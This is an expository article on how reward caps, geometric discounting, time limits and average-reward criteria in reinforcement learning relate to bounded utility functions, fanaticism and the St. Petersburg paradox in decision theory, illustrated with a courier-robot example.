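# Bounded rewards and discounting as utility bounds in reinforcement learning

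## Rewards, returns and utility functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. Programs that play Atari games learn this way, and chatbots are partly trained this way. Rewards arrive one step at a time, and the learner's objective is their sum. Over an endless run that sum can be infinite, and two infinite sums can't be ranked by size. Researchers therefore cap the reward at each step, give later rewards less weight (discounting), or stop counting after a fixed number of steps. These methods look similar to the bounded utility functions of decision theory, which set finite upper and lower limits on the value of any outcome and which philosophers have criticized on several grounds. Whether the methods actually amount to bounding utility depends on how rewards and their sum relate to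 utility.

### States, policies and returns

The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent picks an action in the current state, then receives a reward (a single number), and the environment moves to a new state. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each state or, more generally, for each history.

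As an example, a courier robot has a battery that is either charged or low, and it can deliver or recharge at each step. Delivering on a charged battery always succeeds, earns a reward of 1 and leaves the battery low. Delivering on a low battery succeeds with probability 0.8, which also earns 1 and leaves the battery low. Otherwise the robot stalls, which gives a reward of −4 and ends the day. Recharging earns 0 and leaves the battery charged. The day starts with a charged battery and lasts at most three steps.

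A run that ends, like this day, is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Suppose the robot follows a cautious policy and recharges whenever the battery is low. The only possible history is deliver, recharge, deliver, with rewards of 1, 0 and 1 and a return of 2. Under a bold policy, the robot always delivers. With probability 0.64 all three deliveries succeed and the return is 3. With probability 0.16 the robot stalls on the last step, for a return of −2, and with probability 0.2 on the middle step, for a return of −3. The expected return is 0.64 × 3 − 0.16 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.

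The value of a policy in a state is its expected return from that state onward, so from the start of the day the cautious policy has a value of 2 and the bold policy a value of 1. The bold policy gives the higher return nearly two times in three, but the cautious policy is still better because the objective is the average return, not the most likely one.

A continuing task has no last step. If the cautious courier runs forever, it earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and its return is infinite. A better model that charges while it drives earns 1 at every step, but its return is also infinite. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, avoid this problem by comparing policies at finite lengths. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its expected total so far never falls behind. This ranks the better model first, but it does not rank every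 pair of policies. If one courier earns its 1s on steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and a rival earns them on steps 2, 3, 6, 7 and so on, the lead alternates between them forever. The more usual remedy is a discount factor, a number gamma between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gamma to the power t, and the discounted return can be finite even though the task never ends.

### Expected utility and its scale

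Decision theory starts from preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. In this theory, a rational agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

A utility function can be derived from an agent's preferences instead of being assumed at the outset. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not form a cycle. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires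 that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

This theorem's utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that multiplying all utilities by a positive constant and adding any constant to them all leaves the preferences unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this with measuring the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then be 3/4 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam's is 1 and Cardiff's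 is 5. Both scales represent the same preferences, so without further assumptions no holiday has an absolute utility.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward value, such as 7, has no meaning apart from the preferences over behaviour that it helps to represent.

A utility function is bounded if it has a finite upper and a finite lower limit over all possible outcomes. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, defines boundedness in nearly these terms, as the existence of some highest and some lowest value that an outcome can have. (The difference is small: a utility can creep towards a limit that no outcome reaches.)

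The size of a utility bound is meaningful only relative to other differences in utility, since all the utilities can be rescaled together. Suppose that one more good year of life is worth 1 unit above the status quo, and that the upper bound is 1,000 units above it. A gamble that offers a prize with probability p, and otherwise leaves things as they are, then has an expected gain of at most 1,000p. If p is below one in a thousand, the sure year is better than the gamble, whatever the prize. Multiplying all the utilities by a million raises the bound to a billion and the value of the year to a million, but the threshold is still one in a thousand.

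If a utility function is bounded, the gain in utility from any prize is at most some fixed multiple of the gain from the sure year, so when p is small enough, no prize makes the gamble better. If utility has no upper bound, then for any p above zero, however small, some prize makes the gamble better than the sure year. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

Kosonen adds that a cap that is very high compared with the value of ordinary goods can still produce verdicts that look fanatical. In one of Kosonen's cases, the choice is between saving one person for certain and a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. An agent whose utility is capped at 10³⁰ times the value of one life, and is almost linear in lives saved up to 10²⁷, would still take the gamble and let the one person die.

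### The St. Petersburg game

The classic argument for a bound is a coin game that Nicolaus Bernoulli put to a fellow mathematician, in an early form, in 1713. In the modern form someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on flip n the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The chance of heads first coming up on flip n is 1/2ⁿ. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

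which has no finite total. A player who maximises expected winnings should give any finite sum for one go, although three times in four the game pays $4 or less.

Gabriel Cramér replied in a 1728 letter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, that a sensible person gets no more pleasure from a prodigious sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. This is a bounded utility function, perhaps the earliest, and it greatly lowers the game's value. If winnings above 2ᵐ dollars count only as 2ᵐ, the first m terms of the expected-value sum contribute 1 each and the rest together contribute 1, so the game is worth m + 1 dollars. With a ceiling of 2²⁴ dollars, about 16.8 million and within Cramér's range, the game is worth $25.

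Cramér also proposed a milder fix, in which the value of money grows as its square root, without limit. In his version of the game, where the prizes are 1, 2, 4 and so on, this makes a ticket worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithm for the same purpose in 1738. Both fixes work for the original game, but Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that they fail if the prizes grow faster. If the game pays 4ⁿ coins instead of 2ⁿ, the square-root utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. Prizes can be chosen to do this for any utility function without an upper bound, because for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. This is impossible with a bounded function, because no prize can have a utility above the bound.

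The infinite expectation creates worse problems than a high ticket price. The game ranks above every prize it can award, since each prize is finite. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so anyone who gives the offer the slightest credence faces the same problem. A game that awards one unit more at every outcome is plainly better but has the same expectation, much as the two couriers had the same infinite return. However, an endless courier run is a single history with an infinite return, while every prize in the St. Petersburg game is finite and only the average over them diverges. An agent can therefore avoid one kind of infinity and still be exposed to the other.

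If preferences range only over lotteries with finitely many prizes, an agent who assigns utility n to n parcels satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and has unbounded utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore overstates the result when it says that the classical axioms guarantee a bounded utility function because continuity rules out a prize of infinite utility. Boundedness follows only if the agent's preferences extend to lotteries with infinitely many prizes, such as the St. Petersburg game. Bounding utility is thus a further choice, and critics object that it leads to timidity (refusing a very large gain because it adds a very small risk), makes present choices depend on past events that they cannot affect, is insensitive to large numbers of lives, and sets an arbitrary ceiling.

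### The return as a utility function

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis connects the two vocabularies by holding that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Much of the field takes this for granted. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three.

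In decision-theoretic terms, the outcomes of the courier's day are whole histories, from the first step to the last. A policy, run in a given environment, yields a lottery over histories. The bold policy gives returns of 3, −2 and −3 with probabilities 0.64, 0.16 and 0.2, and the cautious policy gives a certain return of 2. If the utility of a history is its return, then the value of a policy is its expected utility, and the reinforcement learner's objective is to maximize expected utility. The learner's utility is then bounded if the returns of all possible histories lie between finite upper and lower limits.

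Bowling and colleagues observe that any utility function over histories can also be converted into rewards. The reward at each step is the change in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility at the end minus the utility at the start, because the utilities in between cancel. Suppose the courier's owner gives a day with at least two deliveries and no stall a utility of 1, and any other day 0. Then the second delivery gives a reward of 1, a later stall gives −1, and all other rewards are 0.

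The reward for a delivery now depends on how many came before it, but standard algorithms require a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward. Suppose an agent moves between two states, each with the same two actions, and the goal is to take a different action in each state, regardless of which action goes with which state. No Markov reward on those states makes both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues prove that Markov rewards suffice exactly when preferences meet the four conditions above and a fifth, about how a preference may change when one more step is added before both histories. In practice, the solution is often to enlarge the state, for instance by including the number of parcels delivered so far.

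Goals that violate independence are harder to accommodate. Suppose a courier must maximise earnings while keeping an average safety score of at least zero. A fast route earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, and a slow route earns 0 and scores 1. Taking the fast route for certain breaks the safety rule, so an even gamble between the routes is better. This preference reverses if each option is mixed, half and half, with the slow route. The certain fast route becomes the even gamble, which keeps to the rule and earns 0.5 on average, and the original gamble becomes one that earns only 0.25. Bowling and colleagues use a case with these payoffs to show that the hypothesis does not cover constrained goals, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the drives of living things often set such minimum requirements.

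The objection counts against Sutton's claim that all goals can be expressed as maximizing expected cumulative reward, but it does not undermine identifying return with utility, because a goal that violates independence has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function either, bounded or unbounded.

The return can represent the agent's own preferences or those of a designer who sends the agent rewards, a distinction Bowling and colleagues make. With most trained systems, a designer writes the reward function. Their theorem also does not guarantee that the return is bounded. It covers discount factors below 1, but also a factor of exactly 1 at every step, in which case its conditions do not stop the total from growing as the history gets longer.

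## How a reward cap and geometric discounting keep the return finite

The return over an endless run is finite if every reward lies within some fixed distance R_max of zero and the discount factor gamma (γ) is below 1. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) usually state the two conditions together. The cap limits the size of each reward, and discounting shrinks the weights on later rewards fast enough that the sum of the weights is finite.

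### The bound

If r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Each reward has an absolute value of at most R_max, so the absolute value of the return is at most R_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …). The sum in brackets up to γⁿ equals (1 − γⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − γ), which approaches 1/(1 − γ) as n grows. The return therefore lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds the part of the return that comes after step n, whose absolute value is at most R_max × γⁿ⁺¹/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so the running total converges to a finite number.

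With R_max = 1, the bound is 100 for a gamma of 0.99, 1,000 for 0.999 and 10,000 for 0.9999. A courier that earns 1 at every step reaches the bound exactly, so its return at 0.99 is 100, while the cautious courier, which earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, gets about 50.3. Without discounting, both returns were infinite. Discounting also ranks the two couriers whose lead alternated forever, because the one that delivers on step 1 now has the higher return, by about 0.005.

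The derivation involves no averaging, so the bound holds for every possible history. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) proves the same for rewards that are lists of several numbers, with the whole distribution of returns inside a ball of radius R_max/(1 − γ). The discounted return is therefore a bounded utility function in the decision theorist's sense when the cap is fixed and γ is fixed below 1.

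Because utility has no absolute scale, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) can multiply the return by 1 − γ, which keeps returns between 0 and 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The size of the bound relative to a single reward still depends on γ. The best possible future is worth 100 times as much as a single immediate maximum reward when γ = 0.99, and 10,000 times as much when γ = 0.9999.

### Why a unique value function exists

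Algorithms can't add up endless histories one by one. Many of them instead start with a guess V of the value of each state and improve it with the Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

new V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′) over possible next states s′].

Let d be the largest gap between two guesses, V₁ and V₂, in any state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves in four steps that updating both guesses once reduces this gap to at most γd.

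1. Pick a state s where the updated V₁ is the higher of the two, and let a be the action that gives V₁ its maximum there.
2. The update of V₂ is a maximum over all actions, so it is at least as high as the number that a gives. Using a for both guesses can therefore only widen the gap.
3. Both numbers now contain the same reward r(s, a), which cancels. This leaves γ times the average of V₁(s′) − V₂(s′).
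4. An average of gaps can't exceed the largest gap, so the difference is at most γd. The same reasoning covers the states where V₂ is higher.

A map that shrinks all distances in this way is a contraction. It can't leave two different guesses unchanged, because the distance d between them would have to shrink to at most γd. Repeated updates also converge. If the first update moves the guess by c, the second moves it by at most γc and the third by at most γ²c, so the total movement is at most c/(1 − γ).

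Suppose the courier's day ends only if the courier stalls, and gamma is 0.9. If the initial guess is 0 for both battery states, the largest error is 5.26, and successive updates reduce it to 4.74, 4.26 and 3.84. The values settle at 5.26 for a charged battery and 4.74 for a low one. An initial guess of 100 for both states leads to the same values. Delivering on a low battery would be worth only 3.41, so the cautious policy is best.

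The limit is also the highest value that any policy can achieve, including policies that randomize or depend on the whole history. The survey proves this by applying the update's equation n times, which shows that the limit is at least as high as any policy's expected reward over n steps plus a remainder, γⁿ times the expected value of the state that the policy reaches. If values are bounded, the remainder vanishes as n grows. The proof needs the reward cap for this bound, but not for the shrinking itself, because the rewards cancelled in step 3.

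Convergence slows as gamma approaches 1. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 updates when gamma is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. Policy iteration, which computes the exact value of the current policy before improving it, typically needs only 5 to 10 rounds for either gamma.

These methods assume that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities. Q-learning does not need them, and moves its estimates a little towards each sampled outcome. The survey's proof that Q-learning converges requires bounded rewards, infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. In this proof, the reward cap also limits the noise in each sample.

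### Effective horizon and half-life

Rewards from h steps ahead onward carry a fraction γʰ of the total discount weight. The effective horizon is the h at which this fraction falls to a chosen level. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sets the level at one half, which gives a horizon of ln 2/ln(1/γ), or roughly 0.69/(1 − γ). Delaying a reward by this many steps also halves its weight.

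| Gamma | Bound on the return if R_max = 1 | Half-life in steps | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 46,050 |

The 44 and 459 in the last column match the update counts above because, starting from a guess of zero, k updates compute the best return obtainable in k steps. The remaining error therefore comes from rewards further ahead.

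One can also choose a horizon to meet a target accuracy ε. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) cuts the run off after (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(4V_max/ε) steps, where V_max is the largest possible return, which loses at most ε/4. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, 600 steps are enough, and the discounted rewards after them add up to at most 0.25, out of a maximum return of 100.

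Geometric discounting gives the agent the same horizon at every step, whereas under some other discounts the horizon grows with the agent's age. In either case, the horizon limits how much later rewards can matter only if rewards are capped. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 459 steps ahead has about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, but if it could be a million times larger, it could still determine what the agent does now.

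### Gamma as a survival probability

Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but at every step its run has a probability 1 − γ of ending, whatever the agent does. The run is still going t steps later with probability γᵗ, so a reward at that point adds γᵗ times its size to the expected total, exactly as it would under discounting. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to choose γ for industrial equipment. A process with hourly decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps, needs a γ of about 0.999998, which gives a half-life of about 39 years.

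The equivalence requires a constant risk that the agent knows. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives γ = e^(−λ) for a risk of λ per unit of time, and uncertainty about λ leads to a different discount curve. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out that a fixed γ may also be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or action, as it does for the courier, which can stall only when it delivers on a low battery. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore keeps γ as a background risk and adds a separate chance of continuing for each state and action.

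Every policy has the same value whether gamma is read as a discount factor or as the chance of surviving each step, but utility is bounded only under the first reading. At a gamma of 0.99, a courier that earns 1 per step has a discounted return of exactly 100. If gamma is the chance of survival, the courier's total is random, with an average of 100 and no upper limit, and it exceeds 1,000 about once in 23,000 runs. The expected return can therefore be finite even when utility over histories is unbounded.

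### When rewards grow

Discounting alone doesn't guarantee a finite return. Suppose the reward starts at 1 and grows by 2% a step, and gamma is 0.99. After discounting, each reward is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times the one before, so the terms keep growing, reaching about 17,000 after 1,000 steps, and their sum is infinite.

The return can be finite without a reward cap. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the reward starts at 1 and grows by 1% a step, each discounted reward is 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999 times the previous one, and the return is 10,000. Rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on give a return of 9,900. The return stays finite in both cases because discounting outpaces the growth in rewards. At this discount factor, a reward that grows by a fixed percentage gives a finite return only if the growth rate is below a limit of just over 1% a step.

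Economists need this more general theory because money and consumption have no natural cap. The standard approach goes back to work by Steven Lippman and Jaap Wessels in the 1970s, and it changes how one measures the distance between two value functions. Each state s gets a positive weight w(s), large where values are large, and the gap in that state is divided by w(s). The economics survey gives two conditions that replace the cap:

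- The reward in state s is never further from zero than some constant c times w(s).
- After one step, the expected weight is at most λ times the current weight, with γλ below 1.

The Bellman update then shrinks weighted distances by the factor γλ, and the rest of the argument still holds. The expected return from state s is at most c × w(s)/(1 − γλ), which reduces to the earlier bound if every weight is 1. The factor λ can exceed 1, as in the 1% example. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) studies a control problem with unbounded costs in which the expected weight stays constant from step to step, so λ is 1 and the update shrinks weighted distances by γ.

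This guarantee is weaker than the one from a reward cap. It limits the average return from each starting state, but there may be no single limit that holds for every state, and the return from a single history can exceed the limit for its starting state. An agent that meets these conditions can have a well-defined best policy and still have unbounded utility.

The growth condition is strict because it must hold in every state. Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, considers a saver who discounts each year by a factor of 0.95. The usual condition then fails if savings are expected to grow by more than about 5% in any one state of the economy, and stocks can easily return more than that. Toda replaces it with a condition on long-run average growth. If years of 10% growth alternate with flat years, the good years violate the usual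 condition (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045), but the factor over two years is 1.045 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993, which is below 1, so the new condition holds.

Toda also shows that the condition can't be weakened much further. Suppose a saver has no other income and gets utility equal to the square root of spending. If savings grow by 11% every year, waiting a year multiplies the discounted utility of spending everything by 0.95 × √1.11, or about 1.001. Each further year of waiting multiplies it by the same factor, so the value of the problem is infinite. But a saver who waits forever never spends anything and gets no utility.

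Rewards with no lower limit cause a separate problem. In a common growth model, the reward is the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The economics survey proposes a weight of 1 + |log k| for an economy with capital k, which keeps the weighted value function finite. However, a planner with any amount of capital can choose to consume almost nothing, so the reward in a single state has no lower limit. No finite weight on that state can therefore satisfy the first condition. *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below* (2019) handles many such problems by transforming the Bellman equation, and combines this with weights when rewards are also unbounded above.

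### When rewards have heavy tails

A reward can also have a modest average but occasionally be enormous. Suppose a customer tips the courier according to the St. Petersburg game, but with prizes of 1.5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. The average tip is ¾ + (¾)² + (¾)³ + … = 3, but the tip has no upper limit and its variance is infinite. The contraction argument still works because the Bellman update uses only the average reward. But if an agent has to learn that average from samples, one huge tip can distort its estimate for a long time.

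Work on this problem replaces the cap with a moment condition, which requires the average of |reward|^α to be finite for some α above 1 and at most 2. An α of 2 means finite variance, and smaller values allow infinite variance. The coin-flip tip meets the condition for any α up to about 1.7. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) study tasks with a fixed number of steps per episode and no discounting. Their algorithm's regret, the total shortfall against the best fixed policy, grows roughly as T^(1/α) over T episodes, even if an adversary chooses the losses (rewards with the sign reversed). Ignoring constants, regret after a million episodes is about 1,000 with an α of 2 and about 3,400 with an α of 1.7. If the losses come from fixed distributions, regret grows only logarithmically.

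The algorithm skips extreme losses when it updates its estimates and adds a correction for the resulting bias. In effect, this puts the cap in the learning rule instead of the reward, and the objective still counts every loss in full. The algorithm needs α and the size of the moment as inputs, so the designer must still know something about the tails.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) proves that the slower learning is unavoidable in a family of one-step problems, where no method's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than T^(1/α). The guarantees weaken less when the variance is finite. The method in *Quantile of Means* (2026) keeps its main regret guarantee, up to a constant, for non-negative losses whose variance is finite but unknown. It loses only a refinement that tightens the guarantee when the best policy's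 value varies little, because the proof of that refinement needs a strict bound on losses.

All these conditions require a finite average. With the original St. Petersburg prizes, the courier's expected reward would be infinite on the first delivery, whatever the discount factor.

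## Why a cap on each step does not cap utility

If no reward can exceed 1, the courier can never receive a St. Petersburg tip. But its run can be very long, and a thousand steps that earn 1 each add up to as much as one reward of 1,000. Whether a cap on rewards also bounds utility depends on how the agent weights the steps and how it ranks gambles.

### Rewards, returns and preferences

Rewards are bounded if every reward in every possible history lies within a fixed distance R_max of zero. Returns are bounded if the totals for all possible histories lie between two finite limits. Preferences among gambles are bounded if a bounded utility function represents them.

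Capped rewards give bounded returns if the weights on the steps have a finite total W, because the return then lies within R_max × W of zero. Geometric discounting meets this condition, and so does what Hutter calls quadratic discounting, where step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) and the weights add up to 1. If the weights have no finite total, the return from a long enough run of maximum rewards exceeds any limit. With a weight of 1/k on step k, a courier that earns 1 at every step has a return of only 14.4 after a million steps, but the return still grows without limit.

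Some tasks limit the return without discounting. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise has a return of 0 or 1, however long the game lasts. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) identify goal-seeking preferences for which utility equals some function of the state at the end of a run minus the same function at the start. If that function is bounded, so is utility, for any number of steps.

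If an agent ranks gambles by expected return, its preferences are bounded exactly when its returns are. An agent that instead maximises its chance of earning at least 100 has a bounded utility function (1 if it succeeds, 0 if not), even when returns have no limit. A trained policy may not rank gambles by expected return either, so a bound on its training objective may not bound its preferences.

### The St. Petersburg game in time

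Suppose the St. Petersburg game sets the length of the courier's run instead of a money prize. If the first heads comes on flip n, the courier runs for 2ⁿ steps and receives a reward of 1 at each step. Every run ends and no reward exceeds 1, but the expected undiscounted return is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

The game causes trouble even for an agent that never computes an infinite total. Bowling and colleagues prove their theorem for gambles over finitely many histories, each of finite length, so it does not cover the complete game. But their rule for comparing policies at ever greater lengths still applies. The game's expected total after 2ᵐ steps is m + 1, so a sure run of 100 steps stays ahead until step 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, and the game leads at every step after that. The same happens with a sure run of any finite length, so the rule always ranks the game higher.

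With a gamma of 0.99, a run of N steps is worth 100 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ), which never exceeds 100. The terms of the sum, which were all 1, become 0.995, 0.985, 0.966 and so on, and the tenth is only about 0.1. The whole game is worth about 6.8, the same as a guaranteed run of 7 steps. Its value rises to about 10.1 at a gamma of 0.999 and 13.4 at 0.9999. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds only about 3.3, but the value grows without limit as gamma approaches 1.

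Making the prizes grow faster, as Menger did, cannot make the game's value infinite under geometric discounting, because no run can be worth more than 100. It can under weights of 1/k. The game is worth about 2.1 with those weights when the runs last 2ⁿ steps, but if they last 2^(2ⁿ) steps, every term in the expected-value sum is at least 0.69 and the total is infinite again.

### Episodes without a time limit

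Designers often set gamma to 1 for tasks that end. However, even if a run is certain to end, its return may have no bound, and even its average return may be infinite. Suppose a battery with no maximum charge gains or loses one unit at each step, with equal probability, and the run ends when the battery is empty. The battery eventually runs out with probability 1, but the average time until it does is infinite.

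Uncertainty about the chance of breaking down can have the same effect. Suppose this chance is the same at each step, but the courier doesn't know it and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its probability of surviving t steps is then 1/(t + 1). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the expected length of the run is infinite, even though it would be finite for any known chance above zero.

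The expected return is finite if the task has finitely many states, the agent knows the transition probabilities, and every policy eventually reaches the end. But the return from a single run can still be arbitrarily large. If each step gives a reward of 1, an agent that maximises expected undiscounted return would give up a certain run of 100 steps for a one-in-a-billion chance of a run of a trillion steps, because the gamble has an expected return of 1,000.

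A time limit restores the bound, because a run that stops after H steps has a return within R_max × H of zero. A limit of 1,024 steps gives the St. Petersburg game in time an expected return of 11, and a limit of about a million (2²⁰) gives it 21, just as Cramér's ceiling did for money. With R_max = 1, a limit of 1,000 steps gives the same bound as a gamma of 0.999. But the limit counts the first 1,000 steps in full and ignores the rest, while discounting gives each later step slightly less weight.

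### Average reward

Another way to handle endless tasks is to maximise the long-run average reward, which researchers call the gain. This is the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m as m grows. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain does too, and the designer doesn't need to choose a discount factor.

The limit does not always exist. In an example from Hutter, rewards of 1 and 0 alternate in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the average swings forever between about one third and two thirds. One can instead use the lowest value the average keeps returning to.

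A worse problem, noted in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023), is that the gain does not depend on the rewards from any finite stretch of time. (In an MDP, or Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.) A courier that idles for a million steps and then earns 1 at every step has a gain of 1, the same as one that works from the start. The St. Petersburg game in time has a gain of 0, because every run ends and earns nothing afterwards. Average reward therefore avoids the infinite expectation only by making the game worth no more than a single step.

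Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that in simple environments an agent can follow any policy for the first k steps and lose nothing, provided it behaves optimally afterwards. Since this is true for every k, the agent can always postpone optimal behaviour without loss, but if it postpones forever it receives no reward.

The gain can also jump when a policy changes only slightly. A courier that earns 1 per step has a gain of 1, but a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down permanently at each step lowers its gain to 0. With a gamma of 0.99, the same risk lowers the return only from 100 to 99.99.

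### Blackwell optimality

A natural fix is to keep the gain as the main criterion and break ties by earlier rewards. The tie-breaker is the bias, the sum of the differences between the expected reward at each step and the gain. The courier that idles for a million steps has a bias of −1,000,000, while the one that works from the start has a bias of 0. If policies also tie on bias, one can build further tie-breakers in the same way, each from the one before. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses this idea to look for policies with the best bias. After solving the original problem, its method solves a second average-reward problem in which the reward is minus the estimated bias.

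A policy that is best at every level is called Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. Equivalently, it maximises the discounted return for every γ close enough to 1. Suppose a courier can start work at once in an old van and earn 0.9 per step, or spend 10 steps fitting out a new van and then earn 1 per step. The return is 0.9/(1 − γ) with the old van and γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) with the new one, so the new van is better if γ is above about 0.9895. Fitting it out in 10 steps is therefore Blackwell optimal. Taking 11 steps would give the same gain but would not be Blackwell optimal, because the return is lower at every γ between 0 and 1.

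Such a policy exists in every task with finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the standard proof:

1. If an agent always takes the same action in the same state, the value of its policy is a ratio of two polynomials in gamma.
2. The difference between the values of two such policies is also a ratio of polynomials. Either it is always zero, or it is zero at only finitely many values of gamma.
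3. There are finitely many policies and states, so there is a last value of gamma below 1 at which any two policies change places.
4. A policy that is optimal at some gamma above this value stays optimal all the way to 1.

They also prove that every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal when gamma is above some threshold, and they give a formula for a gamma that is certain to be high enough when the rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. In practice, Dewanto and Gallagher explain, if gamma is extremely close to 1, a computation with finite-precision arithmetic may select only for gain or bias and miss the finer distinctions.

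Learning these policies from data is harder. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two policies. One has a gain of 2 and earns 3 immediately, while the other has a gain of 2 + θ and earns nothing at first. The first is better if θ is 0 and the second is better if θ is even slightly positive, but no amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0. The paper's algorithm treats nearly equal gains as ties and gradually narrows the margin. Its chance of recommending a wrong policy falls to zero, but it can certify its answer in finite time only if a single policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias.

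*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the length of its response is limited, so its return is bounded even without discounting. For γ near 1, the value of a policy is approximately p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)), where p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of the successful responses. Accuracy therefore comes first, and the discount only breaks ties between equally accurate policies, in favor of the one with shorter successful responses.

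If gamma is too low, a short but unreliable policy can score higher than a longer, reliable one. In one example, with numbers filled in, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in 2 steps scores higher than one that always succeeds in 3.1 steps on average, unless gamma is above about 0.91. In experiments on mathematics problems, training with discounting substantially shortened responses and matched the accuracy of undiscounted training.

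Blackwell optimality does not give the agent a bounded utility function, even though each reward is capped. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure one-off gain of B and a gamble that has a probability p of raising the reward by δ at every step forever. The gamble is worth pδ/(1 − γ), which exceeds B for every γ close enough to 1. The Blackwell criterion therefore ranks the gamble higher, however small p and δ are, which is fanaticism about the long run. It also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because the gamble is better than the sure gain at any p above zero and worse at p = 0, so no p makes them equally good. In a single finite task, an agent with a fixed γ above that task's threshold would choose a Blackwell-optimal policy and have bounded utility, but no fixed γ is high enough for every task.

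### Bounded utility with no best policy

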